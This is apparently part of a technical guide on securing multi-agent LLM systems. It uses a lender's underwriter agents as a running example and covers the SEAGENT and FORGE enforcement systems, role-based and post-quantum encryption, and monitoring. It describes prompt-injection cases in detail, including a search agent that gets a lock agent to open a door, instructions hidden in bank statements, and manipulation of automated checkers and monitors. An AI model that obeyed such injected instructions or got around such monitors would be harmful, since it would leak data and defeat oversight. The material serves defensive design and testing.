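*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this problem in a system of AI agents. A search agent from an outside supplier had hidden instructions to ask a smart-lock agent to open the front door. The search agent had no access to the lock, but the lock agent did what it asked. Instructions hidden in retrieved text could make a trusted search agent send the same request.

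At the lender, the confused deputy is an underwriter agent that obeys instructions hidden in a bank statement. Its credential and every signature are valid, so the only sign of trouble is where it sends the text of the credit report.

Mandatory information-flow rules control that next step. Ordinary code applies them to every action, so a manipulated model can't override them. AgentCrypt's wrapper enforces one such rule by limiting who can read a model's output. The two systems below also control harmful actions that reveal no secrets, such as paying out a fraudulent loan.

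#### SEAGENT

SEAGENT, the system that Ji and colleagues built, relies on labels that someone assigns in advance. A tool's labels describe:

- what it acts on
- whether it reads, writes or executes
- how sensitive the action is
- how private its results are
- how reliable its results are

Agents have a label for whether someone has verified them, and databases have labels for reliability and privacy.

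During a task, SEAGENT builds a graph with an arrow for every message, tool call and result. Before a tool runs, SEAGENT checks the paths leading to it against a list of rules. One rule blocks any tool of moderate or high sensitivity if a path leads to it from an unverified agent, however many agents are in between. The path from the search agent through the lock agent to the door matches this rule, so the door stays locked.

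On AgentDojo, a test with banking, travel and office tasks, injected instructions succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAGENT. The lock attack was only a case study because Ji and colleagues found no large test set for confused deputies. In a separate test with SEAGENT's memory component, they report no noticeable loss of usefulness, but average accuracy fell from 72.97% to 68.29%, and accuracy on tasks with two tools fell from 74.39% to 50%.

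The rule for unverified agents wouldn't protect an underwriter from the lender's own intake agents, because the lender has verified them. Another rule blocks sensitive actions after an agent has read unreliable outside text. But every loan application includes documents from the applicant, so an underwriter under that rule could almost never approve a loan.

#### FORGE

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, which allows more precise rules. FORGE records which earlier messages and results may have influenced each action. Its rules are in Datalog, a logic language for databases. The main example blocks action $a$ if it sends something outside, depends on untrusted text and depends on secret data:

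$$\text{ExternalSend}(a) \land \text{Tainted}(a) \land \text{HasSecret}(a) \Rightarrow \text{Deny}(a)$$

Both properties carry over from one event to the next. If event $e$ depends on an earlier event $e'$, then

$$\text{Tainted}(e') \Rightarrow \text{Tainted}(e), \qquad \text{HasSecret}(e') \Rightarrow \text{HasSecret}(e)$$

An email based on a summary of a bank statement is tainted even if three agents relayed the summary. An underwriter that has read both the bank statement and the credit report can still write to compliance, but it can't email an outside address.

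In a small test, an agent with written instructions not to leak data sent top-secret information to an attacker in all five trials. With FORGE it did so in none. Palumbo and colleagues also ran AgentDojo five times with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks. All the agents below had a basic defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results:

| Additional protection | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
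|---|---:|---:|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A model preselects the allowed tools | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE with the strict rules from FIDES | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE with its own rules | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The FIDES rules forbid consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted text, so the agent completed only a third of its tasks. FORGE's own rules check whether the user asked for the action and where details such as the recipient came from. These rules let the agent complete far more tasks, but its completion rate was still 21 percentage points lower than with the basic defence alone.

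The few attacks that still had an effect worked through the agent's final written answer, which FORGE didn't check in this test. At the lender, such an answer could contain the credit report, so the wrapper has to treat every answer as an outgoing message. FORGE's guarantee also holds only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action and records every relevant influence, and the guarantee is only as good as the policy.

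Neither system can prevent a harmful action that an agent's role permits. Leong's external checks rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records and prevented every deletion outside an agent's permitted area. But in 31 of 42 trials, an agent with a valid permission caused unwanted deletions inside that area. A manipulated underwriter that approves a bad loan is also acting within its role, so the lender still needs an independent review of large loans.

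### Roles that are too broad

Roles tend to gain members because adding an agent to an existing role is easier than creating a new one. If a fraud-checking agent needs one number from a credit report, an engineer may give it the underwriter role, which lets it open every report.

If each of $n$ role holders has a probability $p$ of being manipulated in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one is manipulated is

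$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each reader independently has a $p = 1\%$ chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 7.7% for the lender's 8 readers and 18.2% for 20. In practice, the failures aren't independent. A document that fools one agent will probably fool other copies of the same program running on the same model, so one attack could expose reports through several agents at once.

The lender can spot an overgrown role by checking the key server's log for members that never open a report, or that open reports for applications nobody assigned to them. It should make every approval expire after a few months unless a manager renews it, and create a narrower role when an agent needs only part of the data. *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* also recommends repeatedly rechecking agents that have already passed a check.

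Requiring permission for the current job, in addition to a role, narrows access further. Palumbo and colleagues tested this in a system of agents that assess drug side effects. An agent could query drug-label data only if its user had the right role and a supervisor had approved that particular session. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. With FORGE enforcing these rules, they made none. All 15 answers were correct in both cases. The average time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds because agents had to request approval and try again.

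*A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that access should also depend on the purpose and setting of a request. In its example, a senior manager gets a detailed financial summary, while a junior analyst making the same request gets an overview without client names. The paper proposes a separate reasoning engine to make these decisions but doesn't test one. Part of that engine would still be a learned model interpreting the request, so an attacker could try to mislead it too.

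The lender can get much of the benefit with ordinary code. The tool that fetches the credit report can encrypt the credit score to the fraud-checking role and the full report only to underwriters and compliance.

### Data with the wrong tag

When a tag names too few roles, someone complains because, for example, an underwriter can't open a report. Nobody notices when a tag names too many, since every agent can still do its work. Removing the extra roles later doesn't recall copies that agents have already opened.

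The risk is greater when a language model does the tagging. A model that tags 1,000 documents a day with 99% accuracy gets 10 wrong every day. These errors may not be random, since an applicant could add text to a document to make the model treat it as harmless. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues list the same trick among their ten attacks on agent cards, where an attacker uses text to ask an automated checker for a favourable verdict.

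The right label can be a matter of judgement, even when people check it. Ji and colleagues had a model propose labels for SEAGENT and people correct them, but SEAGENT still blocked two legitimate tasks because Wikipedia was labelled an unreliable source. They suggest marking Wikipedia as trusted in a real deployment. That would prevent these false alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so instructions hidden in an article could then get past the rule that blocked the tasks.

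Language models can also introduce mistakes into the rules. FORGE can use one to translate a written policy into Datalog, but Palumbo and colleagues do not guarantee that the translation is right. They recommend checking that each requirement has at least one rule and that each rule is based on the original text.

The lender should tag data by its source wherever possible. Everything from the credit bureau is a credit report, so the tool that fetches it can tag it without a model. For emails and uploaded documents, the wrapper can start with the narrowest tag and let a model propose further restrictions. A person should approve any wider access. Compliance should regularly check a sample of tags against the documents. The auditor can't do this alone, because it isn't allowed to read the reports.

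### An agent that changes after approval

Budzyn and colleagues describe the rug pull, in which a supplier offers a useful agent, waits until customers trust it and then makes it harmful through an update. They recommend pinning the agent to a particular version or cryptographic hash, approving new versions only after a check, and monitoring the agent while it runs. Pinning stops unannounced code changes, but it doesn't help if the approved version was designed to misbehave later.

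A hash of an agent's program doesn't cover the agent's memory. An underwriter agent can run the same code as yesterday and behave differently because it has stored a manipulated note.

It is harder to pin the version of a model that the lender rents over the internet. Leong found that the same attack's success rate on particular models changed between test periods. The model name returned with an answer didn't prove which version had produced it, so the lender's version check at each credential renewal is only as reliable as the provider's statement.

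Labels can also become outdated. SEAGENT's labels stay fixed while the system runs, so an agent marked as trusted remains trusted after a harmful update until someone changes the label.

Such changes may show up as messages to new destinations, unfamiliar tool calls or an unusual number of opened reports. The lender can also give each underwriter program a fixed set of harmless test applications every day, some with hidden instructions, and suspend the role if the results change. Passing doesn't prove the program is safe, because a malicious update could stay inactive during testing.

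### What a good record is worth

The 2015 proposal by Zhou and colleagues for cloud storage includes ratings for role managers and scores for each role's members. A role loses trust if its manager excludes qualified users or if its members leak data.

A role's rating can't be higher than that of any senior role that inherits from it, because members of the senior role can read the same data. At the lender, the "credit-report reader" role could be rated no higher than the lower-rated of the underwriter and compliance roles. If nobody knows who leaked a document, suspicion is split among all the roles with access, and larger roles get a larger share. This gives role managers a reason to keep their roles small.

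A member's score uses the same formula as a role manager's rating. If the role has received $h$ documents in total, and the member had opened $s$ of them before they leaked, the score is

$$\frac{h-s+1}{h+2}$$

Suppose three of 100 credit reports leak. Agent 14 had opened all three, and every other underwriter had opened one. Agent 14 scores $98/102 = 96.1\%$ and the others score $100/102 = 98.0\%$. Agent 14 rightly has the lowest score, but a system that removed only members below 50%, the threshold in some of the paper's examples, would not remove it. The lender would learn more from a list of the agents that opened all the leaked reports than from the scores.

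A restart would also erase an agent's bad record within the role if the lender counted every restarted agent as a new member. In this model, a new member starts with credit for all the documents the role has already received. An underwriter that joined after 1,000 reports would start at $1{,}001/1{,}002$, or 99.9%.

The more basic objection is that a language model's past good conduct doesn't constrain what it does next. An employee with a good record often has a reputation to protect and remembers the rules from one day to the next. An underwriter agent may handle 1,000 ordinary bank statements correctly and then obey instructions hidden in the next one, because none of the earlier statements tested whether it would resist them. An attacker can also choose when to send the manipulated document.

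Records still help identify programs that often make ordinary mistakes and trace repeated leaks to their source. They shouldn't give an agent wider access or exempt it from information-flow rules.

### What role names reveal

An attacker can learn from a role name such as "lender/underwriter" which agents can open credit reports. The skills listed on agent cards can reveal much the same. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues collected 310 of these cards by scanning 36.1 million internet domains. Kavathekar and colleagues assume that an attacker knows every agent's role and tools. That assumption is sensible for the lender too, because an agent that answers questions about loan approvals reveals its job whatever its name is.

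Some encryption schemes can keep the role out of the ciphertext. In the Boneh-Franklin form of identity-based encryption, the ciphertext neither contains the role name nor lets an outsider test a guess at it. Each wrapper can try its own role key and use the message's integrity check to see whether the key works. Zhou and colleagues' role-based encryption also requires a reader to know only its own role, not the role the sender chose.

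Predicate encryption, which Jonathan Katz, Amit Sahai and Brent Waters developed in 2008, can hide a rule with several roles. Suppose underwriter is number 7, compliance 9 and intake 4. The sender turns the rule "7 or 9" into a polynomial that is zero only for those numbers:

$$(z-7)(z-9) = 63 - 16z + z^2$$

The ciphertext hides the coefficients $(63, -16, 1)$, and a reader's key contains $(1, z, z^2)$, where $z$ is the reader's role number. Decryption multiplies matching entries and works only if the products add up to zero. An underwriter, with role number 7, gets $63 - 112 + 49 = 0$ and can open the message. An intake agent, with role number 4, gets $63 - 64 + 16 = 15$ and can't. The scheme also hides the 15, so the agent learns only that its role isn't on the list.

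The broker still needs a delivery address. If the lender puts all messages in one shared queue, every agent has to download each message and try to decrypt it. With 20 agents and 200 messages a day, that is 4,000 attempts a day, which is manageable for this lender but not for a very large system. Random queue names avoid the extra work, but the broker can still see which agents read each queue.

Traffic patterns can still reveal an agent's role. If the fetching tool sends a long message after every loan application and the same six agents respond, those six are probably the underwriters. Requests to a key server create a similar pattern. Making all messages the same length hides their size, and sending them on a fixed schedule with some dummy messages hides when real work happens. These measures add traffic and delay, and they don't hide the recipients from a broker that delivers messages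 to individual agents.

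## Choosing a method and checking that it works

A lender that trusts one of its own servers may not need to encrypt to roles. Its fetching tool can store each credit report on that server and send only a reference, such as "report 4417", through the broker. The intake agents and the orchestrator pass on the reference. When an underwriter requests the report, the server checks the underwriter's role credential and sends the report over a TLS connection that bypasses the broker.

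### When a trusted server is enough

A server that checks every request can shut a former underwriter out of all reports, including old ones, with one change to a list. It can enforce rules that encryption handles badly, such as "underwriter AND NOT auditor" or "no more than 1,000 reports a day". It can also correct a wrong tag before anyone opens the report, and losing a key in a restart doesn't end an agent's access. But anyone who runs the server or breaks into it can read everything, and every reader has to be able to reach it.

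Three facts decide between the two:

- **Untrusted relays.** If the agents and servers that carry a report may all read it, TLS is enough. If some may not, the lender needs either references or encryption. Encryption is better when the report has to travel with the message, for example because the reader can't connect to the lender's server.
- **Several organisations.** A credit bureau may refuse to keep its data on the lender's server, and the lender may refuse the reverse. With encryption, neither has to trust the other's storage.
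- **Stored messages.** Queues, logs and backups keep copies that the server doesn't control. Encryption protects these copies wherever they end up, as long as the keys are somewhere else.

AWS's *Secure multi-agent orchestration* similarly calls for signing and encrypting messages that cross trust boundaries or pass through intermediary services. It places systems that rely only on transport encryption at the lowest of five maturity levels. But the higher levels specify only message signing and the queue service's own encryption, so a lender could reach the top level while the queue service still handled every report in plain text.

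The lender should send references if it runs its own database and trusts the administrators, and should encrypt the reports if they wait in a cloud company's broker. The gatekeeper combines parts of both approaches, because it checks the role at every first reading but keeps the role keys away from the stored reports.

### The cost at 5,000 reports a day

Suppose the lender now handles 5,000 credit reports a day with the same eight readers. It wraps content keys with ML-KEM-768, the middle of three security levels in FIPS 203. This is NIST's post-quantum standard for sharing secret keys, meaning it is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

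ML-KEM doesn't let the sender choose the secret it shares. The sender gets a ciphertext $c_i$ and a random secret $z_i$ for each reader, then uses the secret to encrypt the content key:

$$(c_i, z_i) = \mathrm{Encaps}(pk_i), \qquad W_i = (c_i, \mathrm{Enc}(z_i, K))$$

FIPS 203 sets the size of each ciphertext $c_i$ at 1,088 bytes, so eight ciphertexts take 8,704 bytes and two take 2,176. The encrypted content key adds about 48 bytes to each, so a wrapped key takes about 1,136 bytes. A key wrapped using elliptic-curve cryptography takes about 80 bytes.

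| Method | Wraps per report | Bytes for the wraps | Who else could read every report | Removing one underwriter |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Trusted server | 0 | 0 | The server's operator | Change one list entry |
| Key wrapped for each holder | 8 | 9,088 | An impostor in the directory, from then on | Change one directory entry |
| Shared role keys | 2 | 2,272 | Anyone who copies a role key | Send 6 holders a new key and update all senders |
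| Gatekeeper | 2 | 2,272 | An operator with the role keys and the stored reports | Add one entry to the revocation list |
| One MLS group per role | 0, but 2 group messages | About 400 | The fetching tool and any outside moderator | Make one Commit |
| IBE to role names | 2 | About 300 | The key authority | Send 6 holders a new key at the next date |
| ABE | 1 | About 500 | The key authority | Replace the attribute and its holders' keys |
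| RBE | 1 | 460 or more | The administrator | List the agent in every later message |

The sizes in the last four rows are estimates for today's elliptic curves, so they aren't directly comparable with the ML-KEM figures. Post-quantum signatures would make the MLS messages far larger.

Size shouldn't decide the choice for this lender. Eight wraps add 45 megabytes a day and two add 11, while the reports come to 250 megabytes if they average 50 kilobytes each. The signature adds about as much to message size as the wraps. Budzyn and colleagues give 2,420 to 4,627 bytes for a signature with ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, compared with 64 for an elliptic-curve one. Even the smallest ML-DSA signature is larger than two wrapped keys. They add that an ML-DSA signature is faster to check than an elliptic-curve one, so the disadvantage is the extra data to send.

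The last two columns matter more, and the gatekeeper does better on them with 50 replacements a day. If one underwriter and one compliance agent open each report, the gatekeeper's key server re-wraps 10,000 keys a day, or one every nine seconds. A single machine can easily handle that load, but the lender should run at least two in case one fails.

### Why quantum computers would break pairings

Pairing-based encryption is secure only if nobody can find $s$ from $g$ and $g^s$. A large quantum computer could do so with Shor's algorithm, which finds repeating patterns. Take the toy master secret $s = 42$ and the public value $P = g^{42}$, and consider

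$$f(x, y) = g^x \cdot P^y = g^{x + 42y}$$

Adding 42 to $x$ and subtracting 1 from $y$ leaves the result unchanged, and the size of that step is the secret. An ordinary computer would have to search an enormous range to find it, but a quantum computer can find it efficiently.

In Boneh and Franklin's IBE scheme, $P = g^s$ is public and $s$ is the master secret. One successful calculation therefore lets an attacker compute the key $H_1(\text{name})^s$ for every role and open every message anyone has recorded. In Waters's ABE scheme, the attacker finds $\alpha$ from the public value $e(g,g)^\alpha$. Each ciphertext contains $g^s$, where $s$ is now the sender's secret for that message, so the attacker can compute

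$$e(g^s, g)^\alpha = e(g,g)^{\alpha s}$$

This value hides the content key. The attacker doesn't need any attributes. Ordinary elliptic-curve wrapping is also vulnerable, but there the attacker has to break each reader's key separately.

No quantum computer can do this yet, but someone could record the lender's encrypted reports today and open them later, an attack known as "harvest now, decrypt later". *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) cites warnings from companies such as Microsoft that a capable machine could appear within five years. If that took five years, a recorded report that has to stay private for seven would be exposed for the last two. Deleting the report from the broker wouldn't help if the attacker already had a copy.

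The encrypted body is much less exposed. Budzyn and colleagues consider symmetric ciphers with 256-bit keys safe against this attack, so the lender only has to change how it wraps the content key. Replacing the signatures is also less urgent. A role credential that expired in 2026 is useless to someone who forges it in 2035, but a signed loan approval may have to serve as evidence for years.

### Lattice-based replacements

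A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Lattice-based encryption, including ML-KEM, relies on problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently with a quantum computer, such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position. Cryptographers have known how to build IBE from lattices since 2008 and ABE since 2013, but these schemes generally have large keys and ciphertexts. NIST's post-quantum standards cover key establishment and signatures, but not IBE or ABE.

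In November 2026 Anthropic released a faster quantum attack on structured lattices, whose regular algebra makes encryption more efficient. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such findings, explains that for a fixed number of structured blocks of size $n$, the attack's running time grows roughly as $n^{\log n}$, far slower than exponentially. But ML-KEM keeps $n$ at 256 and gains security by adding blocks. At that size the new attack is much worse than the old ones and would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations.

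*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advises organisations already using ML-KEM to do nothing for now, because a mistake during a rushed change is the greater risk. CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, using the highest security level that each application can support, and making schemes easy to replace. Its assessment is also relevant to IBE and ABE. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, so the case for schemes built on them is stronger, but those schemes are less efficient.

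The lender can avoid the question. With two roles, it can publish two ordinary ML-KEM public keys in a signed list, so it doesn't need a scheme that turns role names into keys. It can also protect itself against a flaw in ML-KEM with a hybrid wrap, which derives the wrapping secret from both ML-KEM and an elliptic curve:

$$z = \mathrm{KDF}(z_{\text{lattice}}, z_{\text{curve}})$$

KDF is a key-derivation function, which mixes the two secrets into one. An attacker has to break both methods to find $z$. At the highest security level, ML-KEM-1024, the ciphertext is 1,568 bytes, so a hybrid wrap is about 1,650 bytes. The lender's two role wraps total about 3,300 bytes, which the lender can easily handle.

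### Deadlines and the December statement

NIST published its final transition plan on October 27, 2026. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) identifies the quantum-vulnerable standards and their replacements. According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), the plan deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at all approved key sizes after 2030. Users can still choose deprecated methods at their own risk. *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that NIST will disallow them after 2035.

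The most important US federal systems have earlier deadlines, at the end of 2030 for key establishment and the end of 2031 for signatures. These deadlines don't bind a private lender, but they will affect what its suppliers sell. NIST expects hybrids to help during the transition, but warns that they add complexity, cost and security risks.

Organisations now have another reason to move to post-quantum encryption. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. They say the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat to the public, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice results. Both companies are moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027.

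The statement doesn't name the affected algorithms, so the lender can't tell whether they include its elliptic curves or a pairing-based scheme. Building a new system on either alone makes little sense. Separate wrapping, role keys and the gatekeeper can all switch to ML-KEM by replacing their key pairs, but a pairing-based system would need a different scheme.

### MAGIQ

*MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) presents a post-quantum system for AI agents. It controls which agents may contact each other, how many sessions they may open, how many messages they may send and for how long. A central registry, the Provider, checks whether two agents may talk before it gives one the other's details.

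Counting messages with a signature on each would be expensive because post-quantum signatures are long. MAGIQ uses a hash chain instead. An agent allowed three messages starts with a secret value $s_0$ and hashes it three times:

$$s_1 = H(s_0), \qquad s_2 = H(s_1), \qquad s_3 = H(s_2)$$

The agent's owner signs $s_3$ and the number 3. The agent reveals $s_2$ with its first message, and the receiver checks that the hash of $s_2$ is $s_3$. The agent reveals $s_1$ and $s_0$ with the next two messages. It then has no values left to reveal, and it can't extend the chain without reversing the hash. The full design includes the session, recipient and position in each hash so that an agent can't reuse a chain. When an orchestrator contacts six agents, a tree of hashes combines their chains, so the owner signs once instead of six times.

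Avizheh and colleagues prove the design secure against an attacker with a quantum computer who controls the network and any number of colluding agents. They assume that users and the certificate authority are honest and that the Provider follows the protocol, though it may try to learn from the data it sees. They also assume that the attacker corrupts agents only before they start communicating, so the proof doesn't cover an underwriter that obeys a malicious bank statement halfway through a session.

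MAGIQ uses a post-quantum version of TLS to encrypt messages between pairs of agents rather than to roles, so an agent that relays a credit report can read it. Each message carries an authentication tag made with a key that both agents know, not a signature, so the lender should keep signing reports and approvals.

The message budget is worth copying because it would limit the size of a theft, though it wouldn't prevent one. Six underwriters sharing 5,000 reports a day open about 833 each. Every first opening goes through the lender's key server, so an ordinary counter could stop an agent at 1,000 a day without a hash chain.

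### Letting someone monitor encrypted messages

Encryption that stops a broker from reading messages also stops a safety monitor from reading them. The monitor can still see traffic patterns, including the spikes in message rates and unexpected communication paths that AWS recommends watching for. But if a manipulated underwriter sends compliance a false summary of normal length at the normal time, those patterns won't reveal it.

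Budzyn and colleagues make the same point about agents in general, which can be fully compromised while the usual measures of system health stay normal. They argue that monitoring has to connect low-level events, such as opening a file, with the prompts and messages that caused them. Otherwise an investigator can't tell whether an odd action came from a user's request, an attack or a model's mistake.

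There are three ways to give a monitor access. The comparison here is based on how the keys work, because nobody appears to have tested them against each other with AI agents.

The simplest way to let a monitor read messages is to make it a recipient of every message, with its own wrapped key. This adds 1,136 bytes to each message and lets the monitor read messages as they arrive. Compliance already has this access to credit reports. However, a monitor that receives every message becomes the best target for a thief, and if it is a language model, a malicious message can manipulate it too. A compromised sender can also attach a useless key for the monitor while giving the real readers a working one. The monitor should therefore try to open every message and raise an alarm if it fails.

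Logging at the endpoints captures more, because each agent's security wrapper records the decrypted text along with the model's tool calls and answers. Budzyn and colleagues point to AgentSight, which intercepts an agent's encrypted traffic from within the operating system and links the model's responses to the actions that follow. However, the logs could become a second archive of credit reports, and whoever controls a machine can falsify its log. The wrapper should therefore encrypt each entry for the compliance role and send it off the machine immediately.

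With split keys, two people have to cooperate to open a message. The sender splits the message's content key $K$ by picking a random $K_1$ and computing $K_2 = K \oplus K_1$, then wraps $K_1$ for the head of compliance and $K_2$ for an outside examiner. Neither part alone reveals anything about $K$. Combining the parts recovers only that message's content key, which is safer than rebuilding a private key that opens every message. But this method is too slow for live monitoring, the two people could collude, and if either loses their key, neither can open the message.

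For this lender, endpoint logs encrypted to compliance are best for routine monitoring, and split keys are best for messages that even compliance shouldn't normally read. The auditor needs neither, because the key server's records are enough for its job.

### Standards for encryption across brokers

The lender can buy or download most of the parts, but no common standard specifies how to encrypt a message to a role and send it through different brokers.

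JSON Web Encryption has a format for one encrypted body with several wrapped keys, which is what the fetching tool produces. It doesn't define roles or specify who holds them. MLS is a finished standard for groups, and in 2025 NIST completed *Recommendations for Key-Encapsulation Mechanisms*, its general advice on mechanisms like ML-KEM. SLIM comes closest to combining encryption and delivery for agents, but it is still an individual draft. In the November version, by Muscariello and colleagues, routing nodes can negotiate hybrid post-quantum keys for the links between them. These keys protect message headers from tampering but don't keep the contents secret.

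Work on a general standard has barely begun. *End-to-End Encryption Standard (lab)* (Pavlovich and Parker, 2026) describes "limited industry collaboration" on encrypting messages across different brokers. Their session at an October 2026 messaging conference was meant to review draft goals and start a roadmap. The lender should therefore include a version number and the algorithm's name in the signed part of every message, so that it can change either later. Its wrappers should accept only algorithms on a fixed list, or an attacker could request a weak one.

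### Acceptance tests

Before using real data, the lender should test the system with invented credit reports. Each test needs a control in which a genuine underwriter opens the same report, because a system that refuses everyone would otherwise pass most of the tests.

| Test | What the engineer does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Non-holder | Gives an intake agent the encrypted report and both wrapped keys | The key server refuses and logs the attempt, and the agent can't decrypt locally |
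| Removed holder | Uses a former underwriter's credential at every copy of the key server | Every copy refuses, though reports the agent opened earlier may remain readable |
| False label | Renames an intake agent "Senior Underwriter" and has it ask for a key, then for a summary | No key, and the underwriter's wrapper blocks the summary |
| Mis-tagged record | Tags a report as readable by intake agents | The source check rejects the tag before encryption |
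| Stolen key | Copies an underwriter's private decryption key to an isolated machine | The key server refuses requests without the agent's signature |
| Authority offline | Switches off the role authority, then the key server | Access stops at the expected time and nothing goes out in plain text |

In the test with a non-holder, ML-KEM doesn't return an error for the wrong private key. It returns a random-looking secret, so the failure appears only when the wrapper checks the integrity of the encrypted content key. A wrapper that skipped this check would pass nonsense to the language model. The engineer should confirm that the wrapper stops with an error and that the error looks the same for every kind of failure.

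Most of these tests involve only ordinary code, so a few runs of each case are enough. The request for a summary is different because a language model may refuse it one time and agree the next. The engineer should vary the wording and also replace the model with a test program that always tries to send the report. The wrapper must block every attempt by that program. If the lender also wants to know how often the model itself agrees to the request, about 300 independent runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% for that kind of request.

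If the source check misses a tag that names too many roles, the tag causes no error. The lender should therefore plant a few mis-tagged reports without telling the compliance team and measure how long its regular checks take to find them. It should also submit a report with no tag, which the wrapper must refuse to send.

The engineer should repeat the stolen-key test, assuming the thief has more of the agent's secrets. A thief with only the decryption key can still open any re-wrapped keys captured earlier. One who also has the signing key and a current role credential can open new reports until the credential expires or someone revokes it, which takes at most about half an hour for agent 21. In that case, the engineer should expect an alarm rather than a refusal. AWS suggests alarms for unusual key use, such as signing by an agent that should only verify. If the thief has the role's own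 private key, they can open every stored report for that role, and the test becomes a drill in which the engineer measures how long it takes to replace the key and re-encrypt the queue.

When the role authority goes offline, underwriters should keep working until their credentials expire and then stop. When the key server goes offline, they should be able to finish the reports they have already opened but not start new ones. At 5,000 reports a day, an hour's outage delays about 208. The wrappers should have no fallback that sends reports unencrypted or accepts expired credentials, even if engineers are under pressure to add one, because an attacker could trigger it by knocking the server offline. Finally, the engineer should restart the key server with an old copy of the revocation list to check that it refuses every request until it has the current one.
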